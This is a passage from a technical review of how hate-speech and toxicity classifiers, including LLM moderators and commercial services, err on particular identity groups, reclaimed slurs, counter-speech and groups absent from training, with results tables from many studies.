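Without matched templates, GLM flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of GLM's 13 false positives for Black people were reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Most gaps in false positives also shrank with matching, but the gaps in misses remained.

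Flagging reclaimed slurs is still an error, and it affects particular communities, which is why audits test these slurs separately. But the error comes from how the models handle slurs, so training them to ignore the identity term would not help.

Some other errors were unrelated to any particular group. MiniMax flagged 27 of the 173 posts that quote hate to condemn it, and these errors were spread evenly across the groups. All four models misclassified the same 26 cases, about ten times the number expected if their errors were independent. Of these, 24 were abuse of individuals or of unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels these non-hateful, so the models were applying a broader definition of hate.

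The gap for women is not inevitable, since MiniMax has almost none and Perspective was as accurate for women as for other groups in 2020. Wang and Song regard the gap as structural because BERT models showed it years earlier and very different models still do.

### Whether the models had seen the test

Röttger and colleagues put HateCheck's cases and labels online, and the *Dataset Card for HateCheck* accompanies a copy on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing datasets. Language models learn from web text, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) predicts that most public test sets with answers will end up in common training data. Developers can also train on the suite deliberately. In *Checking HateCheck* (2022), researchers did this and held out whole categories of cases to test whether the improvement carried over to them.

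Wang and Song do not report checking whether the models had already seen the test data, and results from other datasets are a poor guide because exposure varies so much between models. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang* (2026) tested four models by asking them to pick out original examples of queer slang from slightly altered copies. Qwen3-32B identified 0% of the originals, two Llama models identified between about 10% and 17%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified between 57% and 62%.

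Some models did badly on parts of the suite even though it was public. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama-3 misclassified 94% of the posts that quote hate to condemn it, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. The newer models do far better on the same cases, perhaps partly because the cases were in their training data. Their balanced accuracies above 0.95 may therefore overstate how well they would do on new sentences. Such exposure is less likely to explain the gap for women. The published label is the same for all seven groups, so a model that had memorised the answers should have made fewer errors about women too.

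### Training on edited examples

Researchers also use edited sentences as training data. In counterfactually augmented data, an editor makes the smallest change that reverses the label, for example by turning a sexist tweet into a harmless one. The aim is to teach the classifier what makes a text sexist and not which topics happen to accompany sexism. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, compared BERT models trained on original texts with models that had edited texts in their training data. The tests below use texts that mention a gender or identity, except that the hate-speech model faced the whole of HateCheck. The first figure in each cell is for original texts only, and the second is for training that included edits:

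| Task and test data | F1 | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, same source as training | 0.81 → 0.76 | 21% → 41% | 17% → 9% |
| Sexism, tweets from another source | 0.57 → 0.65 | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck cases about women | 0.49 → 0.53 | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |
| Hate speech, tweets from another source | 0.60 → 0.65 | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
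| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.67 → 0.88 | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |

The edited examples appear to make the sexism model worse on data from the same source. On new data, they raise F1 in every test, mainly because the model misses less abuse. However, the model also flags more harmless texts in four of the five rows, and its false-positive rate more than doubles on sexism tweets from another source. Simpler logistic-regression models also produced more false positives on all four sets of new data.

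The exception is the hate-speech model on HateCheck, which made fewer errors of both kinds. Sen and colleagues found that the cases it newly classified correctly included positive statements about minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Most edits in the hate-speech data changed emotional words, which may have taught the model to recognise such statements.

BERT models trained on edits to the identity words themselves had the highest false-positive rates on HateCheck for both sexism and hate speech. Training on a mixture of edit types reduced the problem for hate speech without lowering F1. If an editor makes a sexist tweet harmless by replacing "women" with "people", that word is the only difference between the sexist and harmless versions, so the classifier learns to treat "women" as a sign of sexism. Augmentation of the kind that Garg and colleagues used gives both versions of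 a sentence the same label, which is meant to stop the classifier from relying on the identity word.

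## Identity groups that were absent from training

Swapping identity terms or editing examples prepares a classifier only for the groups its developers thought of. The counterfactual remedies did little for the identity terms they left out, even though those terms appeared in the training data. Other groups are missing from that data entirely, perhaps because few people wrote about them on the site it came from, or because people began attacking them only later. A classifier has not learned to associate such a group's name with abuse, but it also has not learned the slurs and stereotypes that people use against the group, so it may miss abuse that contains them.

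### The hold-out test and its control

Researchers simulate a group's absence by removing every example about it from the training data, training a classifier on the rest and testing it on examples about that group. Worst-group accuracy does not cover this case, because its groups also appear in training. The simplest comparison is with the same classifier's score on other groups. However, a lower score on the missing group may reflect the lack of relevant training examples, or comments about that group may be hard to classify even after training on thousands of them.

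To separate the two, researchers need a second classifier, trained on the same amount of data with the group included and tested on the same comments. Let A be the first classifier's score on the other groups, B its score on the missing group, and C the second classifier's score on that group. Then

A − B = (A − C) + (C − B).

The first part, A − C, remains even when the classifier has seen the group, so it roughly measures difficulty. The second part, C − B, is the drop in performance caused by the group's absence from training.

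In *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024) took 100,000 training comments from Civil Comments, removed those marked as mentioning a religious identity, such as Christian, Muslim or atheist, and trained BERT on the rest. The model scored an F1 of 0.65 on test comments that mention no religious identity and 0.57 on the 7,514 that do.

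The main results do not include C, the score on religious comments for a model trained on all the data. An appendix reports it as 0.60 for comments that mention Christians, 0.59 for Muslims, 0.62 for Jews and 0.52 for atheists. The atheist group is small, so the score for all religious comments should be about 0.60. About 5 of the 8 points therefore reflect the difficulty of the comments, and only about 3 reflect the absence of religion from training.

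Removing the religious comments also made the training set smaller, but this probably mattered little, since more than tripling the full training set raised F1 by only 1.5 points. A bigger problem is that Schäfer and colleagues trained each model only once, so a 3-point difference and the smaller gains from their remedy could partly be due to chance.

The remedy, adversarial correction, adds classifiers that use the model's internal representation of a comment to predict which identity it mentions. Training changes the representation to make those predictions fail. Schäfer and colleagues varied what information training aimed to remove: the specific identity (Muslim), its class (religion), or whether the comment mentions any identity.

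| Training without religious identities | F1, non-religious comments | F1, religious comments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Hide the specific identity | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Hide the identity and its class, keep whether there is one | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Hide whether there is any identity | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Mask words associated with identities | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Schäfer and colleagues conclude that hiding specific identities helps classifiers handle identities absent from training. The gains of 1 to 2 points are weak evidence for this. When they trained models on all the comments and tested them on nine other datasets, the corrected models did no better on average than the ordinary one.

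### When the control has too little data

The control can mislead if the two classifiers learn from very different amounts of data. Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups*, trained a recurrent network on HateXplain posts about one kind of target at a time: race, religion or sexual orientation. They chose HateXplain because it names the target of harmless posts as well as hateful ones, and they dropped posts with several kinds of target. The network had to label each post hateful, offensive or normal. The table gives F1 averaged over the three labels, after they had enlarged the training data by translating posts into other languages and back, and balanced the labels:

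| Trained on posts about | Tested on race | Tested on religion | Tested on sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Religion | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The network trained on posts about race did better on posts about religion and on posts about sexual orientation than the networks trained on those topics. Ludwig and colleagues attribute this to the number of training posts, which was largest for race and smallest for sexual orientation.

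Averages over the whole table give a fairer comparison, because each training set and each test set then has the same weight in both averages. The networks averaged 0.513 on the kind of target they had trained on and 0.475 on the others, a drop of about 4 points.

### Which differences between groups matter

Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, compared ten groups. They combined four datasets, including Civil Comments and HateXplain, and drew equal amounts of hate speech against each group from each dataset, so that no single dataset's definition would dominate. In each collection, 30% of the texts were hateful. They trained DistilBERT on one group at a time, tested it on all ten and averaged five runs. The scores are F1 for the hateful class, out of 100:

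| Hate against | Training texts for this group | Trained on this group | Best classifier trained on another group | Worst classifier trained on another group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 27,960 | 70.1 | 39.9 (men) | 14.3 (Jews) |
| Black people | 17,664 | 78.2 | 48.5 (women) | 21.2 (Jews) |
| Muslims and Arabs | 13,712 | 77.0 | 42.4 (women) | 15.2 (LGBTQ+) |
| LGBTQ+ people | 10,544 | 72.4 | 57.3 (women) | 15.8 (white) |
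| Asian people | 7,968 | 71.5 | 44.5 (Latino) | 15.7 (LGBTQ+) |
| Latino people | 7,016 | 68.2 | 49.9 (Asian) | 15.2 (LGBTQ+) |
| Jews | 5,080 | 79.9 | 57.3 (Muslims and Arabs) | 20.3 (LGBTQ+) |
| White people | 2,328 | 70.6 | 49.3 (Black) | 14.8 (LGBTQ+) |
| Men | 1,832 | 47.2 | 58.6 (women) | 14.8 (Jews) |
| Christians | 1,816 | 52.1 | 51.5 (Muslims and Arabs) | 27.6 (white) |

For eight of the ten groups, the best substitute is a classifier trained on another group in the same broad category: race and ethnicity, religion, or gender and sexuality. For the other two, it is the classifier trained on hate against women, which had the most data. That classifier also did better on hate against men than the one trained on hate against men, which had about a fifteenth as many examples.

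Differences in vocabulary between the collections help explain the failures. "Oven" and "gas" are typical of hate against Jews, "bathroom" of hate against LGBTQ+ people, and "bomb" of hate against Muslims and Arabs. Training only on antisemitic posts would give a classifier little evidence that "bathroom" is relevant.

When Yoder and colleagues combined the groups into categories, some of the losses shrank:

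| Tested on hate against | Trained on race and ethnicity | Trained on religion | Trained on gender and sexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ethnicity | 76.6 | 56.3 | 48.1 |
| Religion | 73.7 | 78.5 | 48.4 |
| Gender and sexuality | 41.8 | 30.2 | 70.9 |

The classifier trained on race and ethnicity scored only 5 points lower on religion than the one trained on religion. Yet none of the classifiers trained on a single racial or ethnic group reached 40 on any religious group. More varied training data may have helped the first classifier, but that data probably also included some texts about religious groups, because the two categories overlap. People who post hate speech often treat Muslims and Arabs as one group and attack Jews in racial terms, and Yoder and colleagues put texts that fit two categories into both.

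Yoder and colleagues also tested whether social power matters, since some theorists argue that attacks on dominant groups are a different kind of speech. A classifier trained on hate against marginalised groups scored 61.3 on hate against white people, men, Christians and other dominant groups, while one trained on hate against dominant groups scored 57.9 on the same texts. The researchers conclude that power matters less than identity category, although the first classifier had about twenty times as much training data.

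Averaged over all ten groups, classifiers scored 68.7 on the group they were trained on and 31.6 on the others, a loss of 37 points compared with 4 in the HateXplain experiment. The two experiments used different measures, and the HateXplain network's scores had less room to fall because they were already low. The choice of harmless texts is probably another reason. In the HateXplain experiment these were about the same kind of target as the hateful posts, whereas Yoder and colleagues also used harmless texts with no identity label. A classifier could then do well on its own group partly by detecting mentions of that group, which would not help with any other group.

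F1 also depends on the threshold for flagging a text. When 30% of the texts are hateful, a program that flags everything has an F1 of 46, and only 10 of the 90 scores on unfamiliar groups are higher. Lowering the threshold far enough would have raised the other 80 to at least 46. The scores therefore do not show how much of the loss comes from poor ranking, which would also lower AUC, and how much comes from a threshold that does not suit the new group.

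### Preparing for a new group

Labelled examples of abuse against a new group take time to produce, but unlabelled posts about the group may be available immediately. Ludwig and colleagues tried three domain adaptation methods that use these unlabelled posts. MixUp trains the network on blends of the internal representations of different posts. Adversarial training removes information from those representations about whether a post concerns the old or the new kind of target. Curriculum labelling has the network label the new posts and retrains it on those labels, starting with those with the highest confidence scores.

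Curriculum labelling did best, raising the average F1 on the new target from 0.450 to 0.498. But translating posts into another language and back, and balancing the labels, had already raised it to 0.475 without any posts about the new target. On the third kind of target, which was in neither the labelled nor the unlabelled data, the networks averaged 0.488 after curriculum labelling, so only about 0.01 of the gain depended on having posts about the target being tested.

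No method was best for every pair of targets, and without labels a team cannot tell which one to choose. Curriculum labelling can also reinforce mistakes. When Ludwig and colleagues used it to adapt the race network to religion, F1 on religion fell from 0.52 to 0.51. In one example, the words "hate jews" made the network less confident that a post was hateful.

*Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (Chen, Risius and colleagues, 2024) describes GetFair, a method that is meant to treat unseen groups equally without training on posts about them. GetFair uses a separate filter for each group to remove information about that group from the representation of a post. A second network generates each filter from the word vector of the group's name, so it can produce one for a group that was not in training. Training also pushes the filters for similar groups to be similar.

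The experiments compared GetFair with five other methods on two datasets, each time holding out two groups or categories. The table gives three results from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a collection of social-media posts, with religion and sexuality held out. The last two columns show how far, on average, each category's error rates were from the overall rates.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 | AUC | False-positive difference | False-negative difference |
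|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWBC | 0.505 | 0.669 | 0.692 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| FairReprogram | 0.647 | 0.522 | 0.813 | 0.040 | 0.098 |
| GetFair | 0.711 | 0.659 | 0.826 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

FairReprogram's AUC is close to GetFair's, but its F1 is 14 points lower, so the two methods differ much more in their decisions than in their rankings. LWBC has the smallest differences in error rates between groups, but its accuracy and F1 are about what a program would get by flagging everything in a test set that is half hateful. Such a program would have the same error rates for every group, but it would be useless because it wouldn't separate hateful text from other text.

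GetFair achieves small differences and much better accuracy. But the differences cover only the two unseen categories, religion and sexuality, so they show whether GetFair treats those two alike but not whether it treats them as well as the groups it trained on. Chen and colleagues also did not train a model on the held-out categories for comparison. GetFair also needs a label for the group each post is about. Human annotators supplied these labels in the experiment, but a live site would need another program to do so, and that program might not recognise a new group either.

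### When AUC reveals the failure

Abuse of Asian people changed when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and existing classifiers had not been trained on words like "wuhanvirus". In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) tested how well classifiers handled the new abuse. They trained RoBERTa on four datasets. Two were general collections from before the pandemic. The other two, East-Asian Prejudice and the smaller COVID-HATE, contained pandemic tweets labelled for hostility towards Asian people.

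| Training data | AUC, East-Asian Prejudice | F1, East-Asian Prejudice | AUC, COVID-HATE | F1, COVID-HATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East-Asian Prejudice | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| COVID-HATE | 0.86 | 0.62 | – | – |
| General tweets | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The Wikipedia classifier had an AUC of 0.96 on its own test set and 0.64 on the tweets in East-Asian Prejudice. A classifier trained on East-Asian Prejudice reached 0.94, so the tweets are not simply harder to classify.

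AUC reveals this failure because every tweet in the test set comes from the new situation. If such tweets made up 2% of a test set and the rest were Wikipedia comments with the same rate of abuse, about 4% of the pairs would include one of them. If the AUC on those pairs were only 0.64, the overall AUC would fall from 0.96 to 0.947, which a team could easily overlook.

East-Asian Prejudice differs from the training datasets in its definition of abuse as well as its target, since it does not count criticism of an East Asian country as abuse. But the source of the text and the definition probably do not explain most of the drop. The classifier trained on general tweets did almost as badly as the Wikipedia one, so Twitter's style is not the main obstacle. COVID-HATE, with only 2,319 tweets and labels from another team, was also much better training data than either general collection.

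Nejadgholi and colleagues attribute the results to how openly the tweets express abuse. By their count, 85% of the abusive tweets in COVID-HATE are explicit, with insults or profanity a reader can recognise without knowing about the pandemic. In the part of East-Asian Prejudice they checked, the figure is 8%. The Wikipedia classifier missed "the chinavirus is a biological attack initiated by china", which contains no insult. On the mostly explicit COVID-HATE tweets, the general classifiers had F1 scores about as high as the classifier trained on East-Asian Prejudice.

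Nejadgholi and colleagues therefore looked for implicit abuse to add to the Wikipedia training data. To estimate how explicit a tweet looks to the classifier, they averaged its internal representation with those of two openly abusive tweets. They then measured the share of other texts whose abuse scores rose when their representations were moved slightly in that direction. This share stays near 100% for explicit tweets and is lower for implicit ones. Adding the 3,000 tweets with the lowest shares raised AUC on East-Asian Prejudice from 0.64 to 0.81 and left it at 0.96 on Wikipedia. Adding the 4,000 tweets the classifier was least confident about raised AUC on East-Asian Prejudice to only 0.69, and adding all 16,000 raised it to 0.72. The researchers chose the best number of tweets using the test results, so these gains are somewhat optimistic.

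The pandemic tests changed the source and the kind of abuse together. Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, separated the effect of new groups from that of a new source. They trained three simple classifiers on tweets in which gay people, Jews, Muslims or women are the subject of a negative verb, as in "Muslims bungle everything". They then tested the classifiers on implicit hate from another collection of tweets, which has more varied sentences and targets. The scores are F1 out of 100:

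| Classifier | Same source as training | New source, groups in training | New source, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 74.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| Random forest | 70.6 | 52.4 | 50.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 73.6 | 65.3 | 57.4 |

All three classifiers lost 8 to 18 points on groups they had trained on, and 2 to 8 more on groups absent from training. Parent and colleagues conclude that the new groups are not the main difficulty. The new test set contains only about 400 tweets that attack an identity group, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Some of the new groups may also be harder to classify.

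Some tests may be harder for a classifier than leaving an identity group out of training. In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) trained models on Reddit comments and grouped the comments by the models' internal representations. They then moved comments with similar representations into the test set and trained new models on the rest. F1 for hate fell from about 82 on a random split to mostly between 0 and 25. They found no simple property of the texts that explained the drop, so a developer could not have predicted it from a list of identity groups.

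### Groups outside North America and Europe

Researchers can hold out only the groups named in their data, which in most English datasets are the groups familiar in North America and Europe. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) looked for problem words without starting from a list of groups. They ran Perspective on about 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines, and picked out words that were unusually common in each country's high-scoring tweets. They then put each word into 33 template sentences and grouped the words by how they changed the scores.

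Perspective scored some harmless text too high and some abusive text too low. It gave "You are a Tamilian!" a score of 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" only 0.17. A sentence with the Indian insult "presstitutes" scored 0.18, but the same sentence scored 0.71 when "prostitutes in the press" replaced the insult.

Ghosh and colleagues asked 25 people in each country to rate how offensive the words were. One set of words, including "muslim" and "hindu" for India, considerably raised Perspective's scores for mild sentences. Indian raters found these words no more offensive than words that hardly changed the scores, so the increases were errors. In Nigeria, the corresponding set included "feminist" and "africans", and raters found it more offensive than Ghosh and colleagues had expected. Outsiders might therefore have counted some of Perspective's high scores as errors when local readers would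 not. Local raters do not represent a whole country, though, and the Indian group probably included too many middle-class and upper-caste people.

Ghosh and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on Civil Comments with and without the comments containing any of 120 problem words, which included insults as well as identity terms. Removing those comments lowered the overall AUC only from 0.97 to 0.95, but F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.60.

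After they were removed, the classifier still scored harmless comments containing one of the words above other harmless comments about three quarters of the time. The average BPSN AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.86, and the average negative gap rose from 0.25 to 0.26. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the cause is DistilBERT's pretraining, which included the words. The other words in each comment could also be responsible, because comments about Muslims or liberals tend to share vocabulary with heated arguments, and that vocabulary remained in the training data.

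### What "unseen" means for a language model

For a pretrained model, a hold-out test removes a group only from the labelled examples. BERT had already learned from text about Christians and Muslims before Schäfer and colleagues trained it on comments without religious identities. Outsiders do not know what most large language models were trained on, so they cannot remove a group from the training data or train a matching control. Parent and colleagues avoided these models because the tweets they used for testing might have been in the training data.

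Testing a model on slurs invented after its training ended is a partial solution, because the model cannot have learned them. The pandemic tweets were such a test, since RoBERTa dates from 2019. However, the group itself was not new to the model, and this kind of test works only until developers train the next model on newer text.

Negretti and Raimundo (2024), in *Evaluating Hate Speech Detection to Unseen Target Groups*, gathered about a million tweets on the war in Ukraine to study hatred of Slavic people. An existing classifier flagged 6% of them, but without human labels we cannot tell how many of those flags were right or how much hate it missed.

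Negretti and Raimundo also masked the grammatical subject of 20,000 of the tweets. Another classifier's decision changed for 7% of them, compared with 33% of statements about Latino people from the ToxiGen benchmark. They suggest that the classifier had learned little about Slavic people. But they found the tweets by searching for words like "putin" and "war", so the masked subjects may often not have been identity groups.

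A group can also be missing from the prompt. In the September 2026 tests on HateCheck, the language model Hy4 missed more hate against immigrants after researchers added to its prompt a definition of hate speech that did not list immigrants. A site can run this kind of hold-out test on any model by classifying the same posts with and without the group in the definition, and it does not need access to the model's training data.

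## Known identity groups in unfamiliar contexts

A classifier can also fail on a group that its training data mention thousands of times, if the new text mentions the group in ways that were rare in those data. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths, 2022) uses 39,811 Reddit comments that each contain a slur. Annotators had labelled 52% of them derogatory. Only 553 (1.4%) were reclaimed uses, in which members of the targeted group apply the slur to themselves, even though the dataset deliberately included comments from communities that support those groups.

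Words that usually signal abuse also appear in harmless text, such as when people reclaim slurs or describe themselves. In *Safety-Flag*, two language models flagged a sentence about coming out to one's parents. Counter-speech often quotes abuse to condemn it. In-group humour borrows outsiders' insults, and Kurrek and colleagues cite a median toxicity score of 90% for comments on a parody forum for trans people. They also cite a score above 90% for "I saw his ass yesterday", an ordinary sentence in African American English.

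### Why an identity swap misses the problem

One comment on a news site objected to another reader's reasoning: "I'm pointing out the 'he did this because he is gay' bigotry." Suppose a classifier flags this comment because it cannot distinguish quotation from endorsement. If a tester replaces "gay" with "Muslim", the classifier will probably flag the new version too. It would then pass a test that only checks whether the two decisions match, even though both are wrong. A better test keeps the group and changes the context, for example by comparing the comment with the claim "he did this because he is gay" on its own. HateCheck contains some contrasts of this kind.

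Reclaimed slurs can be harder still, because the same sentence may be friendly from a member of the group and abusive from an outsider. A classifier with only the text as input must give both uses the same score. If every text in a test set appeared once with each meaning, any such classifier would have an AUC of 0.5. Improving on that requires information about the speaker or the setting.

### Adding the community

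Kurrek and colleagues trained BERT to separate derogatory comments from the rest, then trained it again with each comment accompanied by the name of the subreddit (Reddit forum) where it was posted. Another version also included the names of the five most similar subreddits, based on shared users.

| Classifier | F1 | Derogatory comments caught | Reclaimed uses flagged | Other harmless uses of slurs flagged |
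|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.886 | 88.1% | 47.2% | 10.3% |
| BERT with forum name | 0.893 | 88.1% | 39.6% | 9.0% |
| BERT with forum name and similar forums | 0.892 | 87.8% | 39.8% | 8.8% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.608 | 70.8% | 53.2% | 53.1% |

BERT had an F1 of 0.886 but wrongly flagged almost half of the reclaimed uses of slurs. These uses would also have little effect on an AUC, which compares pairs of abusive and harmless comments, because they make up only 2.9% of the harmless comments and therefore of the pairs. Adding the forum name to the input cut their false-positive rate by 7.6 percentage points, or about 42 comments. One comment that was no longer flagged was a trans person's self-description, which used a slur and said that "some of us are actually really cool".

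Adding the forum name corrected 1,364 of BERT's decisions but introduced errors in 1,067 others, including 587 derogatory comments that BERT had caught without it. The name can act as a shortcut, much as an identity term does. A classifier that relies on it will tend to miss real attacks in supportive forums and flag harmless posts in hostile ones. Kurrek and colleagues spread each forum's comments evenly over the training and test data, so the gain applies to forums the classifier had seen in training. The version with similar forums was meant to help with small, unfamiliar ones, but this data can hardly test that because 8% of the forums supply 80% of the comments.

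### Reclaimed slurs and the written policy

A site can also supply context by explaining reclaimed language in a language model's prompt. *Policy Over Purpose* audited how well this works on 300 social-media posts, of which 100 contain the n-word, 100 an anti-gay slur (the f-word) and 100 an insult for women (the b-word). At least five people from the relevant community judged each post, assuming its author belonged to the community too. By majority vote, they classed about 59% of the posts as reclaimed uses, and the audit counted the rest as derogatory.

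The audit covered four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a 7B model trained on WildChat conversations) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), with Perspective as a baseline. Several of the moderation systems cannot label a post "reclaimed" or "derogatory", so the audit counted any post they flagged as "derogatory".

None of the systems agreed reliably with the community. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where Llama's 0.04 was the only value above zero. With a hundred posts per slur, each kappa has a margin of error of about ±0.2, so the small negative values are compatible with chance.

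Labelling every post as reclaimed would be 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only when the prompt included definitions. WildGuard flagged all the reclaimed posts and nearly all the derogatory ones, so its accuracy was 37%. Its developers built it mainly to check requests to chatbots, so this failure is outside its intended use, though sites do use such systems for other purposes.

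Llama Guard flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, and nearly always categorised them as "hate", as it did derogatory uses. Its written policy doesn't explain these errors, because it prohibits content that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race, which a friendly use of a reclaimed word does not do.

Changing the policy text helped some systems. ShieldGemma's hate-speech policy mentions racial slurs, and the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. ShieldGemma's F1 for finding reclaimed uses then rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit. But calling every post reclaimed would give an F1 of about 0.74, so a system can raise this score by flagging fewer posts. Flagging less seems to account for much of ShieldGemma's gain. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed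 posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word the two drops were almost equal (0.15 and 0.13), and for the b-word the probability fell more for derogatory posts.

Definitions in the prompt also raised F1 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma, but lowered it for Llama and the WildChat model. The models' explanations adopted the wording of the definitions regardless of the verdict. *Policy Over Purpose* concludes that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it.

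Unlike the plain prompt, the prompt with definitions also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the community, as the human judges had. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowing the author's group membership, which a site usually can't supply. The general models are also about two years old, so the error rates may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. The audit reports no AUC.

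### Commercial moderation services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. They used four datasets, each balanced between hateful and harmless texts. Two of these, Civil Comments and ToxiGen, show how much the results depend on the kind of text. The abuse in Civil Comments is mostly open, while ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about groups, many of them hateful without using a slur.

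| Service | Civil Comments: AUC | False positives | Misses | ToxiGen: AUC | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.974 | 7.5% | 8.1% | 0.792 | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Perspective | 0.972 | 3.3% | 20.9% | 0.829 | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.869 | 17.1% | 25.6% | 0.872 | 5.6% | about 54% |
| Microsoft Azure | 0.817 | 20.4% | 28.1% | 0.670 | 16.4% | 63.9% |
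| Google Natural Language | 0.674 | 58.4% | 1.8% | 0.650 | 39.1% | 35.5% |

(The paper prints 33.2% for OpenAI's misses on ToxiGen, but the accuracy and F1 it prints beside that figure imply about 54%.)

Perspective ranked the ToxiGen statements fairly well, with an AUC of 0.829, yet it missed three quarters of the hateful ones while flagging almost none of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful statements. OpenAI's AUC was the same on both datasets, but its misses roughly doubled.

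For individual groups, Hartmann and colleagues used pinned AUC. Its known weakness, that the result shifts with the share of abusive comments about a group, matters less here because they balanced the data for every group. The figures below are for Civil Comments:

| Service | Overall AUC | Women | Jewish | Muslim | Black | LGBTQIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.974 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
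| Perspective | 0.972 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI | 0.869 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Microsoft | 0.817 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Google | 0.674 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The overall figures come only from comments on which all annotators agreed. These comments are probably easier to classify, so the differences between groups are more informative than the drop from the overall AUC. Four of the five services did worst on comments about Black or LGBTQIA+ people.

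Google's service had the most extreme error rates. On ToxiGen, it flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jews. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of those 200. Hartmann and colleagues report that its highest false-positive rate for any group was 99%. The services also tended to miss hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people. Replacing a majority-group term with "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, while swapping in terms for Latino people often lowered it.

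To find out which forms of speech caused the errors, two of the researchers read 928 false positives and 1,086 misses from ToxiGen and HateXplain. The ranges below run from the service with the smallest share to the one with the largest:

| Harmless texts that a service flagged | Share of its false positives |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of hateful or political topics | 9–35% |
| Neutral mentions of a group | 6–27% |
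| Counter-speech | 6–9% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 0–10% |
| Dialect | 1–7% |

These figures are shares of errors, not error rates. A service could flag nearly all counter-speech, and counter-speech could still make up only 9% of its false positives because it is rare in the data. Among the misses, 19–28% were implicit hate and another 8–15% referred to the group by a paraphrase or an unfamiliar name.

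### False positives without an offensive word

In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that offensive words only partly explain why LLM moderators flag harmless comments. They gave GPT-4o tens of thousands of harmless comments from three datasets. It was more likely to flag comments with an offensive term, but about half of its false positives contained none, because far more of the comments had no such term. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged the harmless comment "Yes you are."

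When a short comment comes without context, a model has to infer it. To study how models do this, Wang and colleagues prompted three of them to describe who had probably written each comment, and in what situation. They then measured whether the description was closer to a topic, such as politics, than the comment itself was. Descriptions moved further towards debate, conspiracy and politics for comments the model had wrongly flagged than for comments it had correctly passed. This difference was much smaller for racial topics, and close to zero for the topic of Black people.

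An imagined scene is not evidence of how the model reached its verdict, so Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of context directly. They put an introduction such as "In a discussion about politics" before 5,000 harmless comments and compared the false-positive rate with that under a neutral introduction:

| Topic of the introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
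| Politics | +0.26 points | +0.90 | +0.60 |
| Workplace | +0.14 | +0.36 | −0.54 |
| Democrats | 0.00 | +0.38 | +0.18 |
| Republicans | +0.16 | +1.16 | +1.06 |

The effects are in the expected direction but small, at most 1.2 points. They suggest that topic can change how borderline cases are classified, but not that it causes most false positives. The introductions named no racial or religious group, so the experiment doesn't show how much naming one would matter.

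### Whose judgment the AUC measures

Errors can only be counted against correct labels, and people disagree about how to label many of these texts. In *Lost in Moderation*, two researchers read the false positives and thought that 13% of Perspective's were hateful. If disagreement varies with identity, a classifier can get a high AUC by matching the labels of people who misread the group.

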